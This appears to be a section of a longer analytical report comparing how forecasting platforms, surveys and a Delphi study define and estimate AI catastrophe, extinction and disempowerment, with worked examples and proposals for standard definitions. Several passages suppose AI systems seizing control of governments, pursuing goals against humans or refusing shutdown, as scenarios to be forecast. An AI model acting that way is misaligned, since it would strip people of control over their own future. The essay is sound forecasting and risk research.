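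This would not need a large budget. With 1,100 respondents split in half and opinion close to evenly divided, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{550} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{550}} \approx 6 \text{ points},$$

or perhaps 8 after weighting. If wording accounted for even half of the 30 points between Quinnipiac and YouGov, a poll of ordinary size would show it. YouGov's first poll in April 2023, with its 20,810 respondents, could have picked up a difference of about two points.

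## Death thresholds and resolution rules in forecasting questions

Unlike a pollster, a forecasting platform must, at least in principle, decide whether AI has ended the human race, because it scores or pays people according to what happens. It publishes resolution criteria, the written rules for settling each question. On Metaculus, volunteers give probabilities and build a record of scores. On Manifold, they trade shares using play money called mana, and the price of a share that pays out if an event happens serves as an estimate of the event's probability.

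### Metaculus's chain of questions

Metaculus divides its forecast of an AI catastrophe into linked questions. *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018) resolves "yes" if the population falls by that much in any period of five years or less. *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) assumes that such a fall has happened and covers its cause. The catastrophe counts as caused by AI if it resulted "principally from the deployment" of AI systems. A companion question, *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), assumes an AI catastrophe and covers whether the population falls by 95% or more within 25 years.

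The Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) uses the same threshold as the 2022 tournament. An earlier Metaculus question, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), covers extinction from any cause.

| Metaculus question | Forecast | Forecasters | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population falls by at least 10% within five years, by 2100 | 35% | 413 | October 2025 |
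| If so, AI is the cause | 27% | 433 | October 2025 |
| If AI is the cause, population falls by at least 95% | 26% | 299 | October 2025 |
| AI causes a population below 5,000, before 2100 | 2% | 76 | October 2025 |
| Humans go extinct from any cause, before 2100 | 1% | About 1,700 | November 2025 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives a 9.5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and multiplying by the third gives 2.5% for near-extinction. Both estimates are shaky. In August 2025, the forecasts for AI as the cause had a spread of 10% to 50%, which alone would move the 9.5% anywhere from 3.5% to 17.5%. The near-extinction forecast fell from 45% in March 2025, with 241 forecasters, to 26% seven months later, with 299.

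The forecasts are also hard to reconcile. If AI has a 2.5% chance of reducing the population below 400 million and a 2% chance of reducing it below 5,000, then about four in five of the AI catastrophes that cross the first threshold also cross the second. Yet on another Metaculus question, 44 forecasters gave only a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years of the population dropping below 400 million. Both can be right only if tiny groups of survivors usually persist. That seems doubtful, since *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a LessWrong post comparing such questions, cites a median estimate of 4,169 individuals for the smallest population of a species that can survive in the wild. More likely, different people answered each question and nobody had to make the answers consistent.

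Metaculus forecasts from 2022 in the same series, which Hadshar listed beside the tournament's, gave 3.99% for an AI catastrophe and 1.9% for extinction. The 3.99% is probably not directly comparable with the 2025 figure of 9.5%, because the 2022 forecasts seem to give more weight to people with good track records, while the 2025 figures are the ordinary community forecast. The 1.9% also seems to be for a 95% fall in population, which would leave about 400 million people alive, or 80,000 times the tournament's threshold for extinction.

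### Population and deaths

The Metaculus rule is based on population decline and the tournament's on deaths, so a catastrophe can meet the tournament's threshold without meeting Metaculus's. For example, the world's population normally grows by about 4% in five years. If a string of AI-enabled attacks killed 12% of humanity evenly over that time, and births continued as usual, the population would shrink by only about 8%.

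On this point the Metaculus question is stricter, but its forecasters gave a much higher probability. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at about 9%, against Metaculus's 35%. The definition can't explain the gap, so it must come from the forecasters, the date or the incentives.

### Other rules on Manifold

Anyone can write a question on Manifold, so the rules vary. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* has a threshold hundreds of times lower than 10% of humanity but accepts a much narrower range of causes. It excludes deaths from human decisions in which AI is merely a tool. The AI's operators must also have been unable to foresee what it would do, and incidents don't count if the operators knew the risks and ignored them. Read strictly, this excludes the disaster that many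 people at AI companies have warned about, because the operators would have known the risks. At one point, when only eight people had traded, the probability of "never" was 22%, which implies a 78% chance of a million such deaths by 2100.

Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* requires the deaths to occur in less than three months. It was priced at 5%, with seven traders. One commenter asked whether a pandemic that somebody built using AI would "even count," and the page has no answer.

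Many questions set a threshold in money as well as lives, which can make it unclear whether a fall in share prices counts. After the Chinese AI company DeepSeek became famous and technology shares lost around $1 trillion, a reader of *Probability of AI-caused disaster* asked whether that was a disaster. The post's author thought the question writers had more direct harm in mind, but found two questions whose rules didn't explicitly exclude such a loss. One of them, on whether AI would cause a million deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2030, had a forecast probability of 32%.

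### The Delphi study's threshold

Saeri and colleagues used the same kind of either-or threshold in a Delphi study published in June 2026, in which experts answered anonymously over several rounds. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. The catastrophic level covers a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in".

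The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. They left the next level down at up to $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level.

The experts estimated the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 with no new measures against AI risks, and again for a world in which governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts:

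| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | About 17% | 9% |

Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with pragmatic efforts, and no risk fell below 5%. These figures make sense only under the study's own definition, since nobody would expect unemployment to kill a tenth of humanity by 2030. Saeri and colleagues point out that the tournament's much lower estimates for 2030 used a threshold of about 800 million deaths, compared with their one million. They also concede that experts may have focused on the harm that was easiest to picture, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be as bad as 100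 million deaths. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each figure comes from between 34 and 163 people.

Either-or thresholds imply an exchange rate between money and lives, and the rates differ enormously. One Manifold question uses an explicit rate of $10 million per death. The study's definition equates $100 billion with a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. A Metaculus question that the study cites as broadly consistent with its results sets thresholds of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, or $200 million per death. A wave of AI-assisted fraud that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe under the study's definition but would not meet the Metaculus threshold.

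### Three test cases

Three invented futures show where the rules part company.

- The pathogen: in 2028 a terrorist group uses AI to design a pathogen and releases it. Within six months it kills 9% of humanity, about 740 million people.
- The quiet takeover: in 2029 AI systems take permanent control of every government. Nobody dies.
- The empty cradles: from 2030, people who live mostly with AI companions have fewer and fewer children. The population shrinks by 1.5% a year for 80 years, until 70% of it is gone.

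| Question | Pathogen | Quiet takeover | Empty cradles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: population falls by 10% in five years | No | No | No |
| Metaculus: AI as the cause, and near-extinction | Nothing to settle | Nothing to settle | Nothing to settle |
| Metaculus: AI causes a population below 5,000 | No | No | No |
| Manifold: rogue AI kills a million | No | No | No |
| Manifold: AI kills over 5% in under three months | Unclear | No | No |
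| Delphi study: catastrophic harm by 2030 | Yes | Yes | No |

The pathogen would cause the deadliest event in history, but its death toll falls about a percentage point short of the Metaculus threshold. It kills 740 times as many people as the rogue AI question requires, but doesn't qualify there because the AI was only a tool. It might meet the threshold that the Forecasting Research Institute gave its expert panel in 2026, which, read literally, also counts the roughly 4% of people who die of ordinary causes in five years. Those deaths would bring the total to about 13%, enough to qualify as a catastrophe from any source.

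If the pathogen killed 11% instead, Metaculus would have to decide whether the catastrophe resulted "principally" from deploying AI or from the people who released the pathogen, and reasonable judges could disagree. The question about a population below 5,000 has a clearer test, which *Probability of AI-caused disaster* quotes. The event must have been extremely unlikely "but for" the substantial involvement of AI. An attack by a group that could never have designed the pathogen without AI would meet this test. However, the AI's involvement must fall within the year before the event. If the group finished the design in 2026 but didn't release the pathogen until 2028, the event would not count as caused by AI on a strict reading.

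The takeover would resolve almost every question as "no", because all the Metaculus and Manifold questions here depend on the number of deaths. Only the Delphi study's clause about authoritarian lock-in covers it, and only if rule by machines counts as authoritarian.

The empty cradles fail on speed. A population can shrink by just under 2.1% a year without ever losing 10% in five years, and after 80 years at that rate it would have lost

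$$1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 81\%.$$

If births stopped altogether, the population would age, and after some decades more than a tenth of the remaining people would die within a five-year period. The Metaculus question would then resolve "yes" even though all the deaths had the usual causes.

### Why nobody can collect

A hypothetical trader thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will wipe out humanity before 2030, and she sees shares in that outcome selling at 5%. She would buy if the market were about an election, but these shares pay only if she is dead, so she can profit only by selling them to someone else at a higher price. Buying them would therefore be a bet on other traders' opinions.

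Her neighbour Bruno is sure that humanity will survive. He could buy "no" shares at 95 and receive 100 in 2030. Whether he bothers depends on what else he could do with the money. If he can earn a return of $r$ a year elsewhere and the question settles in $T$ years, "no" shares are worth buying only when the price of "yes" is above

$$p^* = 1 - (1+r)^{-T}.$$

With an annual return of 4%, the threshold price $p^*$ is about 18% for a question five years away and about 95% for one 75 years away. Below $p^*$, traders who think the price is too low gain nothing by pushing it up, and those who think it is too high gain too little by pushing it down, so almost any price can last. Manifold has at times lent traders mana without interest, which reduces what they lose by waiting, but the problem remains. The Manifold user Scrooge McDuck concluded in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* that such prices behave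 more like opinion polls, and a commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* called them "mana-weighted polls".

*Probability of AI-caused disaster* reports prices that put the chance of AI wiping out humanity between 12% and 13%, whether the deadline was 2060, 2080, 2100 or 2150. It interprets this as a sign that traders saw little danger after 2060. That may be right, but the prices could also be this flat because nobody had a reason to correct them.

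Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to remove the penalty for betting "yes" on extinction with a market on extinction before 2030 that closes in 2027 and settles as "not applicable". Traders profit if the price moves in their favor before it closes. The market stood at 13% when a conventional market on the same event stood at 5%. Removing the penalty may explain the difference, though Yudkowsky's market may also attract people who share his fears. Its traders are also still predicting what other traders will do, because the market never resolves based on whether extinction happens.

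Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* counts only biological humans, so if everyone moved into computers before then, it could resolve yes and the people who bet on extinction could still collect.

A lower death threshold reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. A commenter on the 5% question thought that an AI able to kill that many people would usually kill everyone, so traders could collect only in the narrow case where half a billion die and Manifold still pays. Suppose a trader gives 20% to AI killing everyone, 1% to this narrow case and 79% to neither. The trader's probability that AI kills more than 5% of humanity is 21%. But money is useful only in the 80% of futures with survivors, and the shares pay in one eightieth of those, so the trader should pay no more than 1.25% of a share's full payout.

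Metaculus has no bets, but its scores have a similar flaw. If a forecaster with a true belief of $q$ states a probability of $s$, and scores matter only when someone is alive to see them, a common scoring rule gives an expected score of

$$(1-q)\,\ln(1-s).$$

That is highest when $s$ is zero, whatever the forecaster believes. Metaculus encourages people to give their true beliefs anyway, and most of them probably do, since points awarded in 2100 are worth little to anyone forecasting today.

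### Substitutes that pay in time

Scrooge McDuck proposed markets on smaller disasters, arguing that the death tolls of plagues and wars follow a regular curve, with small events common and huge ones rare. If AI disasters follow a similar curve, markets on a thousand or a hundred thousand deaths would help estimate the chance of the most extreme ones. The commenter on the 5% question evidently expects no such curve. If AI systems kill either hardly anyone or everyone, markets on small disasters would be little help in estimating the chance of the large one. The markets were also too thinly traded to be reliable. At one point, traders gave 10,000 deaths a slightly higher probability (56%) than 1,000 deaths (55%).

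In 2022 Tetlock, Ezra Karger and Pavel Atanasov proposed ways to reward forecasters long before the outcome is known. One was reciprocal scoring, which the tournament later adopted. They recommended using it as a "shadow", meaning that each time forecasters answer a question that will take decades to settle, they also predict another team's median answer and get a score for that prediction within days. Short-range questions provide both kinds of score, so researchers can use them to check whether people who predict their peers well also predict events well. The three wanted to trust reciprocal scoring only as far as such checks supported it.

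Their other proposal is a cluster of early-warning indicators, events that will either happen or not within a few years. A good indicator is closely related to the long-run outcome but only loosely to the other indicators, so that each adds information. Forecasters can be rewarded for accurate predictions while they are still alive, and anyone can check the result. The remaining difficulty is that the link between indicator and outcome is a matter of judgement.

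In Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, traders gave a 34% chance that AI would reduce humanity below 5,000 people by 2100 if AI causes an "administrative disempowerment" before 2030, and an 8% chance if it doesn't. Only two people had traded, so the figures are little more than an illustration. A separate market on the disempowerment itself could settle in 2030, when the winners would probably still be alive to receive their mana.

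## Proposals for standard definitions and the objections to them

Much of the apparent disagreement about AI catastrophe comes from how the questions are asked, and several writers have proposed better ways to ask them. Some want people to stop giving a p(doom) at all, while others want people to give several numbers instead. Some researchers reuse the wording of earlier questions so that they can compare the answers.

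### Replacing the term

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King urged people who are trying to reduce existential risk to stop using the term, because he thought it was both ambiguous and unpersuasive. Most people find explicit probabilities odd, he argued, and when somebody uses one to support a claim that already sounds odd, they tend to reject both. Campaigners had convinced the world of the dangers of climate change, nuclear war and asteroids without building their case on personal probabilities. He also objected that some people used p(doom) to show which side they were on, and that opponents found it easy to mock.

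For listeners who are comfortable with probability, King's replacement is a description of exactly which class of future events the number covers. For everyone else, he recommends ordinary language, such as saying that humanity is gambling on an unproven technology. Such statements may persuade more people, but nobody can compare two of them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky also dislikes the term, and would rather ask people what minimum policy they consider necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. The answers would probably show more about how each person thinks the danger works. Someone who wants a permanent halt to AI development and someone who wants mandatory safety tests have different problems in mind, even if they both say 30%. But readers on LessWrong found the policy question ambiguous too. It doesn't specify whether the United Nations, American regulators, the AI companies or someone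 else would carry out the policy. Nor does it specify how small the remaining risk must be for a policy to count as preventing extinction, which people would have to state as a probability. One reader who found p(doom) too ambiguous had no objection to asking for the probability of an AI takeover.

### Several numbers instead of one

In *p(doom)*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus separates extinction from what he calls p(catastrophe), the chance of an incident that kills, say, 1% or more of the population. He isn't very worried about extinction in the near future, because it would require killing people everywhere on Earth. He finds catastrophe much easier to imagine. In one of his scenarios, criminals who have bet against the stock market use AI to shut down America's power grid and internet, the United States wrongly blames Russia, and the conflict grows into a war.

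Marcus says that catastrophe seems a lot more likely than doom but gives no percentage for either. He makes doom conditional on superintelligence existing and catastrophe conditional on people adopting AI widely. This is useful for someone who considers superintelligence science fiction but worries about armies relying on mediocre AI. However, if a forecaster gave 5% for doom and 30% for catastrophe, nobody could tell how much of the gap came from the change in outcome and how much from the change in condition.

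Deaths are the wrong measure for some outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment as existential catastrophes, and distinguishes them from disasters that humanity recovers from. Its probability calculation has a separate branch for gradual disempowerment because that need not begin with a disaster.

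A LessWrong writer proposed splitting p(doom) into two figures, one conditional on building superintelligence soon with present techniques and one that takes everything into account. A commenter objected that developers will be using different techniques by the time they can build superintelligence, so the conditional figure could greatly overstate the risk, and that people would quote it as a forecast. Coverage of Christiano's 50/50 estimate showed that the second worry is well founded.

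### Asking the same question twice

Researchers can also make estimates comparable by copying an existing question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asks language models AI Impacts' broadest extinction question word for word. The models' 10% is twice the median that AI researchers gave in 2023. The wording of the question can't explain the difference, but the surrounding text might, because the message sent to the models also described dangers such as AI-assisted bioterrorism and a race between developers, which the human respondents presumably didn't read.

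Thresholds need the same treatment. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, estimated the chance that various disasters would directly kill more than a million people in any one of the next ten years. Marcus's threshold of 1% of humanity is about 80 million people, and the Forecasting Research Institute's 10% is about 800 million. Each threshold is reasonable, but forecasters' results can't be combined into a larger body of evidence unless they reuse one another's thresholds.

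The nearest thing to a common question set is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard of forecasts by leading language models. It keeps the 10% threshold and covers catastrophe from any cause, catastrophe caused by AI, and human disempowerment through AI, over periods from six months to the end of the century. It also has conditional questions, and the forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 under the condition that AI capabilities grow faster over the next six months than each model had forecast.

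The institute asked its expert panel a similar question. In September 2026 it reported a median forecast of 6% from the models for an AI catastrophe by 2050, against 2% from the experts. The comparison is inexact because the dashboard requires AI to be the "proximate cause", while the panel's question requires AI to have caused the catastrophe directly. The four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

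Two other proposals would give people a common set of scenarios to assess. Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, describes a tree of routes to disaster, built at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, in which people enter their own probabilities and see which assumptions separate them from others. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants the US government to have insurers price severe AI scenarios, as it already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks. The insurers would all price the same events, but their estimates would be expected losses in money, which are useful for a cyberattack but not for extinction, because nobody would be left to file a claim.

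### A p(doom) of 20%, written out

Suppose a researcher, Hanna, tells a journalist that her p(doom) is 20%. A full report of her estimate takes a few sentences and a table. She counts a disaster as caused by AI if it wouldn't have happened without AI, so she includes attacks by people who use AI. Her estimates allow for the precautions she expects people to take, except in the table's last column. She gives a 25% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, as the expert panel defines it.

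| Caused by AI | By 2050 | By 2100 | By 2100, if progress is rapid | By 2100, if it isn't | By 2100, with no new precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 2% | 4% | 10% | 2% | 7% |
| Mass-death catastrophe (over 10% die within five years), including extinction | 7% | 13% | 28% | 8% | 20% |
| Disempowerment (more than 5,000 survive but permanently lose control) | 7% | 16% | 34% | 10% | 27% |
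| Extinction or disempowerment | 9% | 20% | 44% | 12% | 34% |

The 20% is in the bottom row. A journalist who wanted a different headline could accurately quote her as saying 2% or 44% from the same table. Readers can check her arithmetic with the conditional columns, since 0.25 × 44% + 0.75 × 12% is 20%. The row for mass death overlaps with the others, so it doesn't belong in the total.

Two of Hanna's colleagues fill in the same table. Omar has been telling people his p(doom) is 3%, and Rosa, like Hanna, has been saying 20%.

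| By 2100 | Hanna | Omar | Rosa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated p(doom) | 20% | 3% | 20% |
| Extinction | 4% | 3% | 18% |
| Mass-death catastrophe | 13% | 12% | 22% |
| Disempowerment | 16% | 5% | 2% |
| Disempowerment, with no new precautions | 27% | 26% | 3% |

Omar was using "doom" to mean extinction. He and Hanna are only a point apart on extinction and mass death, so most of their dispute disappears. The last row shows why they still disagree about disempowerment. They see almost the same danger if nobody does anything new, but Omar is far more confident that people will act. Hanna and Rosa, who seemed to agree, are 14 points apart on both extinction and disempowerment.

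The table doesn't resolve disagreements about how bad an outcome would be. If Omar thinks that life under kindly machines would be fine and Hanna thinks it would be a tragedy, they could agree on every number and still disagree about how much humanity should give up to avoid it.

### Exact questions and inexact knowledge

Hanna's table replaces one percentage with 20, which could easily lead a reader to overestimate how much she knows. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasters have no suitable reference class, meaning a set of similar past events from which to calculate a frequency. The candidates include animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none is much like extinction from AI.

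Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, adds that the public usually meets probabilities in rain forecasts, surgery odds and polls, where somebody has followed a known procedure. When an AI researcher says 20%, listeners also assume a procedure. Valentine compares this to a financial adviser who tells a client that their portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits to guessing. The client would be angry even if the guess was sincere.

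But defining an event precisely doesn't require knowing how likely it is. "Fewer than 5,000 people left in 2100" is an exact description, whether its probability is 0.1% or 30%. If Hanna went back to saying "doom", her own knowledge wouldn't change, but her listeners would know less about what she meant. The real difficulty is that readers may assume the number is as precise as the definition. She can reduce that risk by giving ranges, or by saying first that no good models exist. Valentine thinks such a preface works but is usually left out when the estimate is quoted out of context.

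Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Lohn illustrates how these measures differ with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You know of one star, so the evidence for rolling a star is 1/6. Two sides are known to be blank, so up to four could have stars, and the plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability is 1/3.

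In Lohn's notation, an expert's view consists of certainty in catastrophe (C), certainty in no catastrophe (N), and ignorance, which together add up to 1. The probability is

$$p = \frac{C}{C + N}.$$

A probability of 25% can therefore come from an expert who feels fully informed (C = 0.25, N = 0.75) or from one who admits to knowing almost nothing (C = 0.001, N = 0.003). Lohn applies this to the sceptics and the concerned participants in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, who began with medians of 0.1% and 25%. Nobody asked the participants for C and N, but both groups could have had the same C of 0.0005, with N at 0.4995 for the sceptics and 0.0015 for the concerned group. They would then disagree only about the case against catastrophe and about how much anybody knows.

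The two questions seem more useful than the arithmetic. If an expert has weak evidence for catastrophe and none against it, say C = 0.25 and N = 0, the formula gives a probability of 100%. Combining experts' estimates can also give very different results. In Lohn's example, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they are ignorant about the rest, their combined certainty is 32%, but if they count the rest as evidence against catastrophe, it is 3% or 4%, depending on the method. Lohn acknowledges that these varied results are an important shortcoming, and that experts have had more practice with probabilities.

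How precise an estimate needs to be depends on the decision. Marcus quotes Aryeh Englander, a doctoral student working on such estimates, who says that people in policy care about p(doom) because they would accept larger sacrifices if the figure were higher. In a comment on the essay, Englander suggests starting with the thresholds at which a decision would change. If a government would do the same thing at any figure from 10% to 90%, and every plausible estimate falls in that range, it doesn't need a more precise one.

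### No neutral definition of "doom"

What counts as "lost potential" depends on what people value. One commenter on King's essay gave the extreme example of somebody who cares only about preventing suffering. For that person, a painless end to everything would be the best possible outcome, while most people would call it an existential catastrophe. In a separate discussion, another forum user defined doom as a universe full of AI systems with no moral worth, and didn't much mind whether humanity stayed as it is.

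Forecasters can estimate how likely events are and let readers judge how bad they would be, since no committee will settle that question. The commenter on King's essay proposed defining the events by measures such as a given fall in population, economic output or an index of democracy. Readers can then include or ignore Hanna's row for disempowerment, depending on whether they think machine successors would be as good as humans.

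This removes values from the numbers, but not from the choice of rows. The AI Safety Camp project ran into the same problem. One member who worked on its tree of assumptions decided that the group was stuck because it hadn't agreed on what it was talking about. The member's own tree starts from the conditions that make the world vulnerable to harm, and defines doom as AI making those conditions worse faster than people can correct them. Under its definitions, recommendation algorithms are already harmful AI. Forecasters would have had trouble comparing totals from this tree with totals from the group's.

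### How many questions people will answer

A respondent who has to fill in 20 boxes may stop thinking after the first five. Long definitions also cause trouble, as the expert panel's question about the speed of AI progress showed. In 2023 Rob Bensinger, who had run the two-question survey of safety researchers, made a far more detailed chart for recording people's views. A LessWrong writer thought it was too complex for anything except a single high-effort survey, because in practice "you only get a couple questions".

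Some of the boxes can be calculated from other answers. Hanna's bottom row is a sum, and the column for slower progress follows from her overall figures, her figures for rapid progress and her 25%. That leaves 12 boxes and the 25%, or 13 questions. Researchers can also divide the questions among respondents at random, as AI Impacts did with its three wordings. If 1,000 people each answer four of 20 questions, every question gets 200 answers. But nobody can then check whether an individual's answers are consistent, or work out what share of one person's catastrophe risk is extinction.

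The Forecasting Research Institute notes that language models can answer any number of such questions "without fatiguing". They may also answer them well. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. But he lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges, and two of Hanna's columns are conditional on the speed of progress. Models also can't replace human respondents in a survey meant to find out what people believe.

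### The case for one alarming number

A single vague number has the advantage of fitting into a tweet or a shouted conversation at a party. In September 2026 a few bare percentages turned p(doom) into what Axios called a "gut-level question", which a table of conditional probabilities would not have done. A commenter on King's essay similarly argued that the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close humanity supposedly is to midnight, was effective because everyone understood it as a demand that politicians change course rather than as a real probability distribution.

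The events of that September also support the other side. Evan Hubinger's figure, which drew so much attention, specified the outcome, the cause and the period, but this evidently didn't make it less alarming.

It didn't prevent careless retelling of the number either. The Irish Times headline *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) changed the deadline, just as Shendruk's article had. A standard format can't stop this, but it gives readers an original to check the retelling against. They can't do that when someone has only said that their p(doom) is 10%.

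Harford doubts that exchanging estimates is a good way to begin a serious conversation. He describes a mainframe computer company whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about what form it would take. They could have forecast demand perfectly and still not known that customers would want laptops and game consoles. A correct p(doom) of 20% would likewise do little to help a government decide whether to prepare for an engineered pathogen or for machines that refuse to be switched off. Separate rows for each outcome and cause would help more, but the government would still need someone to describe what those futures might look like.

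### Questions that can be settled and questions that matter

Death thresholds are popular because people can count deaths, but many people who fear AI are worried about other outcomes. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* described gradual disempowerment, a scenario that could unfold without mass killing. A standard based only on deaths would exclude that outcome from estimates of doom.

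For its study of the 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants, the Forecasting Research Institute first wanted a definition of existential catastrophe close to Toby Ord's. After interviewing experts, the researchers couldn't find satisfactory rules for deciding whether an "unrecoverable dystopia" had arrived or humanity had lost its long-term potential. They settled on extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. Their advisers from the concerned side thought this definition would cover enough, but one reader estimated that it covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe the reader expected from AI takeover. In most of the reader's scenarios, the economy booms and a good number of humans survive, but AI systems control nearly everything.

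One of the study's definitions leaves out many bad futures, but its question about when AI would displace humans includes some good ones. The researchers asked that question partly to capture takeover, yet it also covers futures in which people gladly hand decisions to AI advisers. It is unclear whether futures in which humans merge with machines also count. The Forecasting Research Institute admitted that its definition of takeover "may not match people's intuitions about what AI futures are good or bad".

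The reader suggested amending the definition so that AI systems are in control if they could easily kill or torture humans whenever they wanted to. The reader added that the systems must either not have been intended as successors or have turned out so badly that the people who appointed them would regret it. This excludes successors that people chose and would still approve of. The amended definition is much closer to what people fear, but it is much harder to judge whether it has been met, because somebody would have to determine what the AI systems could do but haven't done, and what people would think if they understood the result. The reader regretted that the definition had to be so complex.

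Another option is to ask about a related outcome that people can observe. Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, which comes from a Forecasting Research Institute study, sets a deadline for one form of disempowerment. It stood at 34%, on very little trading. The institute's 2026 panel forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies a published democracy index will class as authoritarian in 2040. The institute reports that the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among them will have become authoritarian by then if AI progress is rapid. Anyone will be able to look up the answer. But a country can later leave the authoritarian category, and the index wasn't designed to detect a government that has quietly handed its decisions to machines.

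Judges in 2100 could confirm that humans had lost control, but not that they would never regain it. The institute's own definition has the same problem, since verifying a million-year collapse would take a million years. This weakens the case for leaving disempowerment out of surveys. A market has to pay out, so it needs a rule that can be applied on a particular date. A survey about 2100 will probably never pay or score most of its respondents, so it mainly needs them to picture the same future. A short description of a world run by machines might be enough for that.
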